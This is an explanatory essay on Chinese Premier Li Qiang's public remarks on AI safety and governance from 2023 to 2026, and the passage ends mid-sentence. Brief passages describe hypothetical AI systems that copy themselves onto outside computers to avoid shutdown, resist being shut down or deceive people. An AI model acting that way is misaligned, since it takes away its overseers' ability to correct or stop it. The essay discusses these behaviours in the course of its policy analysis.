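# Li Qiang on AI Safety, Risk, and the Balance of Development and Security

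## Li Qiang's office, the phrase "development and security", and his remarks in 2023

Li Qiang has been premier of China, and so head of its central government, the State Council, since March 2023. As premier, he has set out the country's position on artificial intelligence (AI) at the World Economic Forum in Davos, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, at G20 summits and before his own ministers. He usually says that AI should develop fast, that governments should keep it secure as it does, and that the rules should rest on broad agreement among countries. He has named few dangers in any detail, so his remarks offer only a small number of sentences from which to judge how seriously the Chinese government takes the risks of AI. Those sentences need close reading, and it matters a good deal who recorded each one.

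Li was born in Ruian, Zhejiang province, in July 1959 and joined the Communist Party in 1983, according to the official biography on the World Economic Forum's *Li Qiang* page. He ran Shanghai as its Party secretary before moving to Beijing. The National People's Congress, the national legislature, elected him premier on 11 March 2023, according to The Express Tribune's *China's new premier says 'high-quality development' a priority* (2023). He also sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Party. He ranks second there to Xi Jinping, who leads the Party, the state and the armed forces.

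Two days after his election, Li told reporters that the new government's task was to "implement and deliver on the important decisions and plans" of the Party Central Committee, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Premier Li Qiang Meets the Press* (2023). He repeated the point to a full meeting of the State Council that August, as reported in Xinhua's *Chinese premier outlines measures to achieve work goals* (2023). Li's statements about AI are therefore strong evidence of what the leadership has agreed to say, but weak evidence of his private opinion. The emphasis is probably the part that is most his own. At the March press conference, he said that departments that handle approvals and licensing should "not just slam on the brake, but also hit on the accelerator". He was talking about officialdom in general, but the remark fairly reflects the tone of what he said about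 technology that year.

### What each kind of source can prove

The safest source is a prepared text, which the government publishes in full, often in Chinese and English. It shows what the government wanted Li to say and what it did not have him say, but not who drafted a line or whether Li believes it.

A readout is an official summary of a speech or meeting. Officials choose its wording, so what it includes has authority. An omission is much weaker evidence, because a readout condenses a whole speech and the cuts can differ by language. On 21 August 2023 Li chaired a State Council study session on the digital economy. According to the Chinese readout by Xinhua, the state news agency, printed in China Securities Journal (2023), he said that China must coordinate development and security. Xinhua's English version, *Chinese premier stresses faster development of digital economy* (2023), covers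 data resources, new infrastructure and "inclusive and prudent" regulation but omits that remark, so someone who read only the English would conclude that security had not come up.

A speaker might stray from the agreed text when answering questions. His answers can reveal what he thinks or knows, but for the same reason they bind the government least. The obvious example from Li's first year is the press conference of March 2023. It may not have been very spontaneous, since several of the ten questioners worked for state or Party media and Li gave many of his answers in numbered points. Nobody asked about AI, though ChatGPT had been released less than four months earlier, and Li did not raise it.

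Press reports need the most care because reporters paraphrase, compress, and add background on Chinese policy that a hurried reader can mistake for Li's own words. After Li spoke to Southeast Asian leaders in Jakarta on 6 September 2023, China Daily (2023) reported that he wanted both sides to strengthen collaboration in fields such as new energy vehicles, photovoltaics and AI. In the full text, *Speech by Chinese Premier Li Qiang at the 26th China-ASEAN Summit* (2023), he proposed closer cooperation only on vehicles and photovoltaics. On AI, he said that China would keep holding an Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Forum, which its neighbours were welcome to join. The difference is small, but much of the argument over Li's views on AI depends on differences of about this size.

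### From Party doctrine to AI policy

The phrase that Li applies to AI, 统筹发展和安全 (*tongchou fazhan he anquan*), is much older than his premiership and was not originally about AI. The verb *tongchou* means to plan several things as a whole, and translators have rendered it as "coordinate", "integrate", "balance" and "ensure both". "Balance" is the most common in English reports and perhaps the most misleading, since it suggests that more of one must mean less of the other. In the official theory, development and security depend on each other. According to an article that Sinocism's *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development* reproduces in Chinese and English, neither can last without the other.

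Xi introduced the phrase into the Party's vocabulary at a conference on foreign affairs in 2014, according to the Center for Strategic Translation's *Integrating Development and Security*. Around the same time he began to use a related slogan, 发展和安全并重, "equal emphasis on development and security". The phrase also comes first in a list of five "integrations" that Xi attached to his doctrine of national security in 2014. That doctrine directs Party members to treat economic, social and political threats to the Party's rule as seriously as military threats to the country, as the introduction to Chen's *What Is the Deeper Significance of the Phrase Leverage the New Security* explains. Xi repeated the phrase at a security symposium in February 2017, and that October's Party Congress made it a major principle of government, according to a chronology by the Marxism Research Network, a Chinese site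 on Party theory. In October 2025 the Party leadership made it a principle of the five-year plan for 2026–30, as China Daily's *Plan to ensure both development and security* (2025) reported.

This history limits what readers can infer from the phrase. An official who applies it to AI places AI under a doctrine that also covers grain, finance and protest, without saying which threat he has in mind. The doctrine's first priority is keeping the Party in power.

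A second difficulty is that the word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". English-speaking specialists tend to use "safety" for protection against harm from a system's own faults and "security" for protection against an enemy who attacks or misuses it. In October 2023 TC260, a Chinese standards committee, circulated a draft whose title appears in translation as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, although the committee's own English title used "security". Translators at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, chose "safety" in most places and explained the choice in a note to a later draft, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*.

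Analysts disagree about whether the ambiguity of *anquan* is only a translation problem. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argues that "AI safety" in Chinese policy documents, though ambiguous, has begun to include the concerns about human survival familiar abroad. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, went further and wrote that China "cares about the same safety risks as us". The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), which quotes both, urges caution. Its example of an "imagined convergence" is a pledge on AI safety that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other Chinese companies signed in December 2024. The two positions are closer than they sound, since a word can come to cover new dangers and still cover the old political ones. Readers can tell which sense of *anquan* Li means when he names a danger beside it; otherwise, the choice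 between "safety" and "security" in English is the translator's.

Regulators wrote the slogan into AI law in July 2023, four months after Li took office. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services are China's rules for chatbots, image generators and similar products offered to the public. Article 3 commits the state to equal emphasis on development and security, the 并重 version, and to regulation that is "inclusive and prudent". In *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China* (2025), the Fudan University scholar Yao Xu describes the measures as red lines around algorithmic manipulation, synthetic media and unsafe training practices. They took effect on 15 August. Li repeated this settled policy six days later, using both formulas, or close variants of them, at the study session on the digital economy.

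Xi gave the slogan its international form on 18 October 2023, when he launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles addressed to all countries. The official English text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), opens with AI's benefits and then its "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges", and asks governments to put equal emphasis on development and security. In the Chinese text, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议*, China calls for a governance framework and standards "with broad consensus" and for AI that is safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer. The specific dangers are mostly political and criminal:

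- the use of AI to manipulate opinion and interfere in other countries' affairs
- misuse by terrorists, extremists and organised crime
- careless military use, above all by major powers

Li's later speeches draw heavily on this document, so his calls for consensus and for AI that people can control are not in themselves new.

### Li's record in 2023

Researchers who worry about advanced AI use more exact terms than the initiative does. A *frontier risk* is a danger that comes from the most capable models, such as a model helping an amateur make a biological weapon. A *catastrophic risk* is a danger of harm on the scale of mass deaths or the lasting disempowerment of humanity, such as a pandemic started with that weapon. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, or the technology as a whole, for example because a system has copied itself onto outside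 computers and its operators cannot shut it down. The terms overlap, but a speaker can accept one and ignore the others. Some of these ideas were already circulating among Chinese officials in 2023, since an early draft of the TC260 standard mentioned deception by AI and the production of biological weapons as long-term risks. The language of control has since appeared in state media coverage of China's top leader. CCTV's *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026) mentions measures to "forestall loss of control" in its account of a keynote by Xi.

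Li said none of this in 2023. His main international speech of the year was at Summer Davos, the World Economic Forum's yearly meeting in China, in Tianjin on 27 June. The full text, *Premier Li Qiang's opening remarks at the 14th Annual Meeting* (2023), mentions AI once, alongside digital technology, as something "creating more favorable conditions for economic globalization". Li named slowing growth, debt, climate change and the wealth gap as global challenges, and warned that COVID-19 would not be the last public health crisis. He did not list AI among these challenges. Because the text is complete, we know that the government, not an editor, left it out.

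Li came closest to discussing risk at the August study session, but the readout is about the digital economy and doesn't mention AI. The slogan takes up one clause of a sentence that then turns to China's strengths and the need to take advantage of the momentum. Li told officials to promote development and regulate at the same time, but he also asked them to make regulation more predictable, which is more a promise to companies than a warning about technology. A month later, at a national conference on industrialisation, officials relayed a written instruction from Xi that contained the same slogan. According to the report that Beihang University reproduced, Li told the audience to study the instruction and carry it out.

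When Li did talk about AI at home, he encouraged its development. On a tour of Hangzhou from 7 to 9 October, he visited the surveillance camera maker Hikvision, watched its AI demonstrations and encouraged the company to keep innovating. At a meeting there, he called for work on "next-generation AI" (Xinhua, *Chinese premier stresses accelerating digital transformation*, 2023). Cao (2023), in *Li highlights need to boost digital economy*, reported the same push, with particular emphasis on AI applications in manufacturing. Neither account mentions risk. Xi launched his initiative, which refers to AI's unpredictable risks, nine days after the tour ended.

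Li did not mention AI on most other occasions that year. It is absent from the full text of his March address to the Boao Forum for Asia, *Following the Vision of a Community with a Shared Future for Mankind* (2023), and from *Remarks by Chinese Premier Li Qiang at the opening ceremony* (2023), given at a trade fair with Southeast Asia in September, though he promoted the digital economy at both. At the ASEAN summit with China, Japan and South Korea, he talked about technology and attacked "de-risking", by which he meant Western efforts to depend less on Chinese suppliers (*Speech by Chinese Premier Li Qiang at the 26th ASEAN Plus China*, 2023). Xinhua's report on his November speech at an import fair, *Chinese premier vows further opening up at high-profile import expo* (2023), covers innovation but does not mention AI.

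Li's *Remarks by Chinese Premier Li Qiang at Session I* (2023), from the G20 summit in New Delhi on 9 September, do not mention AI. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' readout of the next day's session, *Li Qiang Attends the Third Session of the 18th G20 Summit* (2023), includes a sentence about making AI serve human well-being, but attributes it to the leaders attending the summit rather than to Li specifically. It reports Li himself as saying that development was the most urgent issue. The G20 leaders met again by video on 22 November, five weeks after Xi's initiative, and Xinhua's readout, *Chinese premier attends virtual G20 leaders' summit* (2023), does not mention AI. This omission is weaker evidence than Tianjin, since Xinhua may have cut remarks Li made on AI.

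In none of these speeches and reports did Li name a danger that AI poses, and no other remark from that year in which he did so has come to light. His ministries were regulating chatbots by August and Xi Jinping was warning the world by October, so the omission doesn't show that Li or the government saw no danger. More likely, the work was divided. Li spent his first year trying to restart growth after the pandemic, with a target of around five percent, and in that work AI was one more industry to encourage. On 16 January 2024, he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that human beings must control the machines, as reported in Caixin's *China Premier Says Humans Must Control Machines in AI Development* (2024).

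## The "red line" at Davos and the first Shanghai speech, 2024

Li made that remark in answer to a question, after a prepared speech that mentioned AI once. In the full English text, *Davos 2024* (2024), he listed AI with cloud computing, big data and blockchain as technologies that China was applying faster and that would help create new sources of growth. The speech was about rebuilding trust between countries, mainly in economic matters. One of its five proposals concerned science, but the danger he described there was that governments would use technology to contain each other's development. Neither the English text nor the Chinese text, *李强在世界经济论坛2024年年会开幕式上的特别致辞* (2024), has a passage on AI risk. The World Economic Forum's press release from that day, *Chinese Premier Li Qiang Lays Out Proposals for Rebuilding Global Trust* (2024), does not mention AI.

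Klaus Schwab, the Forum's founder, then asked Li about AI governance and the multilateral system, according to a readout by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024). *AI Safety in China #9*, a newsletter from the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, describes Li's lengthy reply to the question of "what role will China play" in governing AI.

Li called AI a "double-edged sword". *From Sam Altman to António Guterres* (Whiting, 2024) quotes him as saying that people loved ChatGPT but that there was also fear "in certain quarters", and that AI posed "risks to security and ethics". He said that people must control the machines, not the reverse. According to AFP's *China premier says 'red line' needed in AI development* (2024), he also wanted "a red line that must not be crossed" and cooperation without "camp-based division or confrontation". The fuller version of the AFP report in Business Recorder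 quotes him as saying that AI should benefit "the overwhelming majority of mankind", not a small group. Concordia AI adds that he gave priority to the interests of developing countries and mentioned two expert committees in Shanghai, one on AI strategy and one on AI ethics, both dating from his years running the city. He announced no new policy.

Li made these remarks in an answer on stage, but several reports attribute them to his address. Whiting, writing for the Forum itself, attributed the "double-edged sword" passage to Li's "special address", and AFP reported that he called for a red line "in a speech". Neither phrase appears in the published address. The mistake matters because an answer on stage is much less binding on the Chinese government than a published address.

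Li must have expected AI to come up, since it was a main theme of that year's meeting and Xi had launched the Global AI Governance Initiative three months earlier. Much of what he said was standard official language, so his answer should not be treated as a spontaneous confession. The reports don't show whether he had the red line in his notes or thought of it on the stage. The English quotations are also probably an interpreter's wording, which is a reason not to read too much into a single word such as "security".

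### What the readout left out

The Foreign Ministry's version covers Li's answer on AI in half a sentence. It reports him as saying that AI should be people-centred and benefit everyone, that good AI needs good governance, and that governments should guide it in a direction "conducive to the progress of human civilization". It omits the double-edged sword, the risks to security and ethics, the control of machines and the red line.

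In AFP's quotation, Li said that people must guide AI in a direction that helps humanity to progress, and "so" there should be a red line. The readout kept the first point but left out the red line. Officials may have thought the phrase too strong, or too likely to raise the question of where the line was. But they were also condensing a long answer into a few words, and nobody seems to have tried to suppress the red line or the remark about machines, since Caixin, a Chinese news outlet, reported both within a day. The omission suggests only that the ministry did not choose the red line as a phrase for other governments to remember.

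### What the red line would forbid

Li did not say what the red line would forbid, at least in these reports. If it refers to his remark about machines, it would forbid AI that people can no longer control, which is close to what researchers mean by loss of control. If it refers to the preceding sentence in AFP's report, it would forbid any use of AI that sets humanity back, which could cover almost anything from autonomous weapons to fraud. He may also have been referring to existing Chinese law, since the scholar Yao Xu later used "red lines" for the prohibitions in China's 2023 rules on generative AI.

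On any of these readings, a government that wanted to observe Li's red line would not know what to do. Li didn't say which capabilities a model must not have, or what threshold, such as an amount of computing power or a test result, would trigger a rule. He also didn't say who would check for violations or punish them. The lack of enforcement is the most awkward gap because, by Concordia AI's account, he wanted everyone to observe the line.

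Two months later, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing published IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). One of its five red lines is that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Evaluators can test a model for that ability. The signatories also wanted developers to prove that their systems would not cross the red lines, and governments to register the largest models and training runs.

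Li's answer was mild compared with that of António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, who told the same meeting that the "runaway development" of AI was an "existential threat", as Whiting reported. More specific language was also acceptable in China. A month earlier, according to Concordia AI, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, had published a white paper that discussed loss of control and the risk of AI contributing to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Still, Davos is the first recorded occasion on which Li said publicly that AI was dangerous as well as useful. His remark about machines is a precedent for his warning in June 2026 that the world risked "losing control" of such technology, reported in The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid losing control*.

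### The Shanghai speech of 4 July 2024

Li gave a whole speech on AI that summer, at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. About 1,000 people attended, including Dilma Rousseff, the former Brazilian president who heads the New Development Bank. The main record is the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs readout, *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony of 2024 World AI Conference* (2024), but reporters quoted a few livelier sentences that are not in it.

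He first described AI as a driving force of a new industrial revolution, then said it faced "new challenges" in law, security, employment and ethics. At Davos he had mentioned security and ethics, but not law or employment. The readout gives no examples of these challenges. "Employment" presumably means lost jobs, but "law" could refer to liability, copyright or crime, and "security" could refer to almost anything the Party's doctrine covers. A year later, at the same conference, he named particular problems, including hallucinations and deepfakes, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025).

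Li then said that China had "vigorously promoted" AI and "attached great importance" to its security and governance, again pairing development with security, but without the slogan. As evidence, he cited Xi's initiative and a Chinese resolution on helping countries build AI capacity. The UN General Assembly had adopted the resolution unanimously three days earlier, with more than 140 co-sponsors, according to China Daily's *China urges consensus on global AI governance* (2024). The resolution was a diplomatic success, but it reflects more concern about unequal access to AI than about the harm the technology might do.

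The rest of the speech consisted of three proposals.

On innovation cooperation, Li asked countries to do research together, let data cross borders, trade equipment freely, connect their infrastructure and keep supply chains secure. In practice, the United States would have to change most, having recently revoked licences for some chip exports, according to *China calls for international AI cooperation* (2024), an AFP report carried by TRT World. China would have to change too, since Li had told the Davos audience in January that his government was still working on rules to meet foreign companies' concerns about moving data across borders. The readout does not address whether any model, chip or dataset would be too dangerous to share. The proposal mentions security only for supply chains, and a government worried about frontier risks might well want to restrict some of the trade that Li wanted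 to free.

On inclusive development, Li proposed that richer countries help poorer ones obtain networks, computing power and data, and that small businesses and the public have cheap, easy-to-use AI services. He said that about 2.5 billion people were still offline and that many developing countries had "not really benefited" from AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *Chinese Premier warns* (2024). The readout includes no sum of money, deadline or statement of who would pay. The proposal is about fairness and has little bearing on safety, but it helps explain why China's approach to governance appeals to countries without large AI companies.

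Under **collaborative governance**, Li turned to risk. He asked countries to coordinate their development strategies, rules and technical standards, to set up an international mechanism with "universal participation", and to agree on a framework and standards for governing AI that had "broad consensus" behind them. The purpose was to keep AI "safe, reliable, and controllable" and in line with humanity's interests and values.

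The wording about consensus came from Xi's initiative, and this is Li's first known use of it. He repeated it in July 2025, adding "as soon as possible", as quoted in MIRI's memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

Universal participation means that all states, rather than a small group, would help set the rules. Li did not say whether the mechanism should be a UN agency, a new organisation or a regular meeting, or whether it could compel anyone to act. "Broad consensus" presumably means less than unanimity, but the readout does not specify how many governments could object before the consensus failed, or whether the United States could be one of them.

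There is a reasonable case for his approach. Rules that China had no part in writing would have little influence on Chinese companies, and countries that buy AI from abroad bear some of the risk without any say in how companies build it. But agreement among nearly 200 governments usually takes years and tends to produce rules that the most reluctant can accept. Only a few countries have companies that build the most capable models, so if the worry is frontier risk, those few could agree on tests and limits first and bring in the others later. Li's proposal neither rules this out nor encourages it.

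Of the three adjectives, "controllable" is the closest to what he said at Davos. It can describe a system that its operators can correct or shut down, or an industry that the state can direct, and a Chinese official could sincerely want both. Xi's initiative already contained all three words, so Li's use of them is not evidence of new concern. The technical standards are the most practical part of the proposal, because engineers could turn "controllable" into a test that a model passes or fails, though Li did not suggest one. By then, officials in Beijing had some material to work with, because the scientists who drew up the March red lines had presented them to senior Chinese officials, who responded with enthusiasm, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Neither the readout nor the press reports of the July speech mention any red line.

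### How reporters and officials condensed the speech

The sentence from Shanghai that sounds most like a warning appears only in press reports. Anadolu quoted Li as saying that the risks of AI "are our common challenges. No country can stay out of it", and opened its report with a warning that no country is safe from those risks. AFP, apparently translating the same sentence, gave it as "No country can be an exception" and connected it with his call for global regulation. It is unclear from these versions whether he meant that every country is in danger or that every country must take part in the response, though the second reading fits the rest of the speech better.

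He also compared the development of AI to "setting sail on a vast ocean", with exciting scenery ahead and storms on the way, as quoted in Semafor's *China tries to keep up with AI curve* (2024). The comparison implies expecting risks and going ahead anyway, which is probably closer to Li's usual attitude than a line that nobody may cross.

The official English accounts also vary in how much detail they keep. Xinhua's *Chinese premier urges consensus-building among countries on AI development* (2024) gives only the titles of the three proposals, omitting both the mechanism and the framework. China Daily kept the framework but not the mechanism. The Foreign Ministry published both the mechanism and the framework the same evening, so neither omission marks a change of policy.

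### The Shanghai Declaration

The conference also issued a declaration that day, which is easy to confuse with the speech. Shanghai Party secretary Chen Jining announced it, according to Concordia AI (2024). The *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024) uses "we" without identifying the group and lists no signatories. In *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance*, Cai (2024) presents the declaration as an extension of Xi's initiative.

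On risk, the declaration is more detailed than anything in the readout of Li's speech. It covers:

- privacy and the theft or leaking of personal data
- hacking and malware
- the use of AI to manipulate public opinion and spread disinformation
- criminal use by terrorists, extremists and organised gangs

It also calls for AI that people can review, monitor and trace, for human supervision of the AI tools used to manage AI risks, and for testing based on levels of risk, which it does not define. Each country would write its own rules "in light of their national conditions". The declaration names the United Nations as the main channel for governance, a choice that the readout does not attribute to Li. Most of the dangers on the list come from people misusing AI or failing to protect data. The declaration calls for "controllability" but does not mention weapons of mass destruction or systems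 that escape human control.

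## The call for consensus and a world organisation, 2025

Li gave another speech devoted to AI on 26 July 2025, at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The main record is an official readout, which Geopolitechs (2025), a website on Chinese technology policy, translated into English. As in 2024, reporters quoted sentences that officials had left out of the readout, including his only specific examples of risk.

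Three days earlier, the Trump administration had released a plan to expand American AI exports to allies and keep the country's lead over China, as Reuters' *China proposes new global AI cooperation organisation* reported. President Trump had also promised to remove "red tape and onerous regulation", according to Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025), an AFP report. Li could therefore easily contrast China's approach with the American one, though he did not name the United States.

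Other speakers were much more alarmed than Li. Dawn reported that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for work on neural networks, compared humanity to someone raising a tiger cub, whose survival depends on training it not to kill once it is grown. The evening before, scientists including Andrew Yao had released the *Shanghai Consensus*, which came out of another meeting in the series that drew up the red lines of March 2024. According to Geopolitechs, the scientists wanted developers to test their most capable models before release and to tell the government if, for example, a model could help an amateur make biochemical weapons.

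### The risks Li named

According to China Daily, Li's examples were machine hallucinations, deepfakes and "AI proliferation". Hallucinations are false statements that a model presents as fact, and deepfakes are convincing fabricated images, recordings or videos, often of real people. Both were already familiar problems with products on sale.

"Proliferation" is harder to interpret. In arms control it means the spread of dangerous weapons to more countries or groups, and the usual Chinese word for this is 扩散 (*kuosan*). If Li used that word, he may have been worried about powerful models reaching terrorists or criminals. But a translator might also use "proliferation" for 泛滥 (*fanlan*), a flood or glut. In that case, he was probably complaining that AI products and machine-made content were everywhere. The readout has only the phrase "risks and challenges", so it doesn't show which word he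 used. The second reading seems a little more likely, given the other two examples. The English word alone is poor evidence that Li warned about the spread of dangerous capabilities.

Two other dangers in the press coverage are even less certain to have come from Li. Bloomberg Tax's *China Premier Warns of AI 'Monopoly' as US Effort Quickens* (2025) paraphrases him as warning about risks "from widespread job losses to economic upheaval". He may well have said something like this, since he had mentioned employment in 2024, but it is not in the readout. The AFP report in Dawn mentions "the potential loss of technological control" in the reporters' own background paragraph on the ethics of AI and does not attribute the phrase to Li.

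Li did talk about control, in more general terms. Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (2025) reports him saying that however the technology changes, it must remain a tool that humans harness and control. He had made almost the same point in an answer on stage at Davos in January 2024, but the Foreign Ministry left it out of its readout. This time officials included it, which matters more than the wording because it made the point part of the official record. It was still a principle about what people should do, and Li did not say that they might fail.

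### Balance as an open question

Li then said that the question of how to balance development and security "urgently requires further consensus from the entire society", as quoted in Dawn. In Party doctrine, the two aims support each other. Li was more candid, since his call for further consensus on a balance implies that the aims can conflict and that people do not yet agree on where the balance lies.

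In Chinese official language, "the entire society" usually means the public, companies and officials together, although several reporters described Li's call for consensus as a global one. He appealed to other countries in a separate passage about governance. Agreement within a society and agreement between governments need not come at the same time. Governments that disagree about how cautious to be in general could still accept the same test for whether a model helps people make weapons.

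Li gave no rule for settling the question, such as requiring developers to show that a model is safe before they release it, or to stop work when a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. Nor did he say what should happen while society decides. In the same speech he promoted "AI+", the government's programme for using AI throughout the economy, and promised more open-source work. Companies keep building in the meantime, so leaving the question open is not a neutral position. In Li's defence, no government had a convincing answer in 2025, and he would have been claiming knowledge that nobody had if he had announced a formula.

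Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang had been firmer at Davos that January. He compared AI to a car and said that a driver cannot step on the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes are under control. This puts control before speed, so an official could reasonably conclude that safety measures should be ready before a company deploys a more powerful system. Li's sentence does not support such a definite conclusion. But Ding did not say how anyone would check that AI is under control, so his remark is no more a rule than Li's. Li had also used the image of an accelerator and brakes in March 2023, when he was talking about licensing rather than AI.

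### Access, innovation and governance

Li proposed wider access to AI, joint innovation and joint governance. To widen access, he offered to share China's experience and products, especially with the Global South. On innovation, he wanted countries to do basic research together and allow more exchanges among companies and specialists, and he said China would release more open-source technology.

If "proliferation" meant the spread of dangerous capabilities, Li's second proposal would contribute to it, and none of the accounts of the speech resolves this conflict. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), it cannot take them back, and users can remove the model's safeguards. But open release also gives poorer countries cheap access to good models, which was Li's purpose, and lets outside researchers look for faults.

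Li said global efforts to govern AI were "still fragmented", with large differences between countries in "regulatory concepts" and "institutional rules" (Cyprus Mail, *China's premier Li proposes global AI cooperation organisation*, 2025). That February, for example, 58 countries, including China, had signed a call for closer coordination on AI governance at a summit in Paris, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. Li called for a framework and rules with broad consensus "as soon as possible". He had asked for such a framework in 2024, but without the same urgency. He did not say which differences were dangerous. Two countries can have different privacy laws without much harm to anyone else, but if only one of them tests the most capable models, a developer can avoid the tests by moving to the other.

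Li's best-known line from the speech, that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, has little to do with safety. In the fullest quotation, he blames "technological monopoly, controls and restrictions" (Parwaz Radio, *China's Premier takes aim at AI 'Monopoly' as US effort quickens*, 2025, a repost of a Bloomberg report). He also complained about a shortage of chips and computing power, so he was almost certainly thinking of American export controls. The summary at the top of Sobhan (2025), *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation*, instead gives the cause as a lack of global consensus. This changes the meaning, since countries could agree on strict rules that restricted the best chips to a few countries and companies.

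### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The largest change from 2024 was Li's proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization, with its headquarters provisionally in Shanghai. In 2024 he had asked for an international mechanism without saying what kind. The organisation's aims were to strengthen governance, respond to the needs of the Global South and narrow the digital divide, according to TechNode's *China proposes new global AI cooperation organization headquarter planned in Shanghai* (2025). No report of the speech mentions a specific task on safety. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The organisation's purposes under the agreement include addressing AI risks collectively and promoting safe AI, but its work is limited to civilian uses, according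 to the international lawyer Magliveras (2026). The functions he lists include aligning rules and technical standards, sharing good practice and matching supply with demand among members, but not testing models or inspecting companies. By 9 November 2026 the organisation had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman. The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force, and the organisation was still being set up.

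### What the Action Plan adds on risk

The conference also issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan on the day of Li's speech. Its 13 points are mostly about growth, infrastructure and access, but it contains more practical detail on risk than any account of what Li said. In the translation by Geopolitechs, the section on safety calls for:

- timely risk assessments and a system for testing AI
- different treatment for different levels and types of risk
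- shared information about threats, and plans for emergencies
- research to make AI systems safer and easier to interpret
- services that people can trace, to prevent misuse

The plan encourages leading countries to help developing ones, including through mutual recognition of safety-testing platforms. Mutual recognition is the plan's most useful idea for answering Li's question, because governments would have to agree on what to measure before they could accept each other's results, and they could later set limits using the agreed measurements. The plan also calls for regular safety assessments of the AI that public bodies use.

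The plan also supports the open flow of "non-sensitive technical resources", which bears on open source and implies that some resources are too sensitive to share. Li's promises of openness, as reported, contain no such exception. The plan does not specify who would decide what is sensitive, or whether a powerful model could count as sensitive.

The plan refers to "unparalleled risks and challenges", but it does not name weapons of mass destruction or AI that escapes human control, and it does not define its levels of risk. By contrast, the *Shanghai Consensus*, which the scientists had published in the same city the evening before, included a specific trigger for disclosure. The plan is also not binding, and a government could endorse every point without placing any requirements on its most advanced developers. To address fragmentation, the plan proposes making the United Nations the main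 channel, with a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. This makes it somewhat unclear what the new organisation in Shanghai would do that the UN could not.

### Consensus and China's competitive position

A sceptic would say that Li's call for consensus mainly helps China compete with the United States. Magliveras places the new organisation in that contest, in which the country that writes the world's AI rules gains influence, and describes it as a project that one state devised and carried out. He also cites a Carnegie Endowment paper by A. Basu, which suggests that China will use the organisation's work to influence discussions at the UN.

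The speech supports this view fairly well. Li criticised technological controls when Chinese companies could not buy the best American chips, and asked for openness when they were doing well with open-source models. He also wanted developing countries, many of them friendly to China, to help write the rules. He asked for nothing that would obviously require China to give up much. The pattern continued in 2026, when Xi combined a call for global governance with complaints about the "overstretching" of national security (Ng and Chan, 2026, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*).

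The best reply is that a proposal can benefit the government that makes it and still be a good one. Guterres, as head of the UN, has no obvious stake in Chinese chip supplies, and he told the 2026 conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The United States was also pursuing its own interests, since its plan was openly meant to preserve an American lead. The organisation's rules give China no formal veto. According to Magliveras, members are to decide by consensus and, if that fails, by a two-thirds vote. China could therefore be outvoted, though a founder and host has plenty of influence without a veto, and very few governments would be voting if most signatories were slow to ratify.

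The sceptic is probably right about the proposals on access and innovation, which closely match China's commercial interests, but the case is less clear on safety. Human control and shared testing would restrict Chinese companies as well as American ones if governments enforced them, and a country interested only in winning would have little reason to raise them. But endorsing principles without enforcing them requires little sacrifice. China would give better evidence of its commitment to safety by accepting a disadvantage, such as holding back a leading Chinese model after it failed a shared test, or letting foreign evaluators examine one. Li offered neither in the reported parts of the speech.

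### The G20 summit in November

At the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, Li again spoke about AI's benefits, the divides between countries and the need for rules, in milder terms than in his Shanghai speech. According to the official readout, he also urged caution about military uses of critical minerals, the metals and other materials that industry and armed forces depend on. Readers could easily mistake this for a remark about AI, because he discussed both subjects at the summit. Xi's 2023 initiative included a warning about the military use of AI, but this sentence in the readout does not show Li repeating it.

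## Warnings about losing control, and the message to officials at home, 2026

On 11 February 2026 Li chaired a State Council study session on AI. According to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026), he told ministers he wanted faster progress in research, industry and use, large-scale commercial applications, and better coordination of data, computing power and electricity. He mentioned governance late in the list, after international exchange, and asked officials to strengthen it by improving laws, policy frameworks, application standards and ethical guidelines.

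The readout does not mention a danger that these tools are meant to prevent. Ethical guidelines, for example, could deal with deepfakes, biased hiring software or a system that resists being shut down. The phrase "development and security" is also missing, but this proves little because Xinhua had cut it from an English readout before. Zhou Bowen, who heads the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, briefed the meeting. Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier who had compared AI to a car that needs working brakes, joined the discussion. Ministers may well have talked about risk, but the English readout does not include any such discussion.

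### One sentence in the Government Work Report

On 5 March Li delivered the Government Work Report, which tells every ministry and province what the government wants done that year. In the official English text, *Report on the Work of the Government* (2026), he said that China "led the way" in AI research and use in 2025. For 2026, he promised to:

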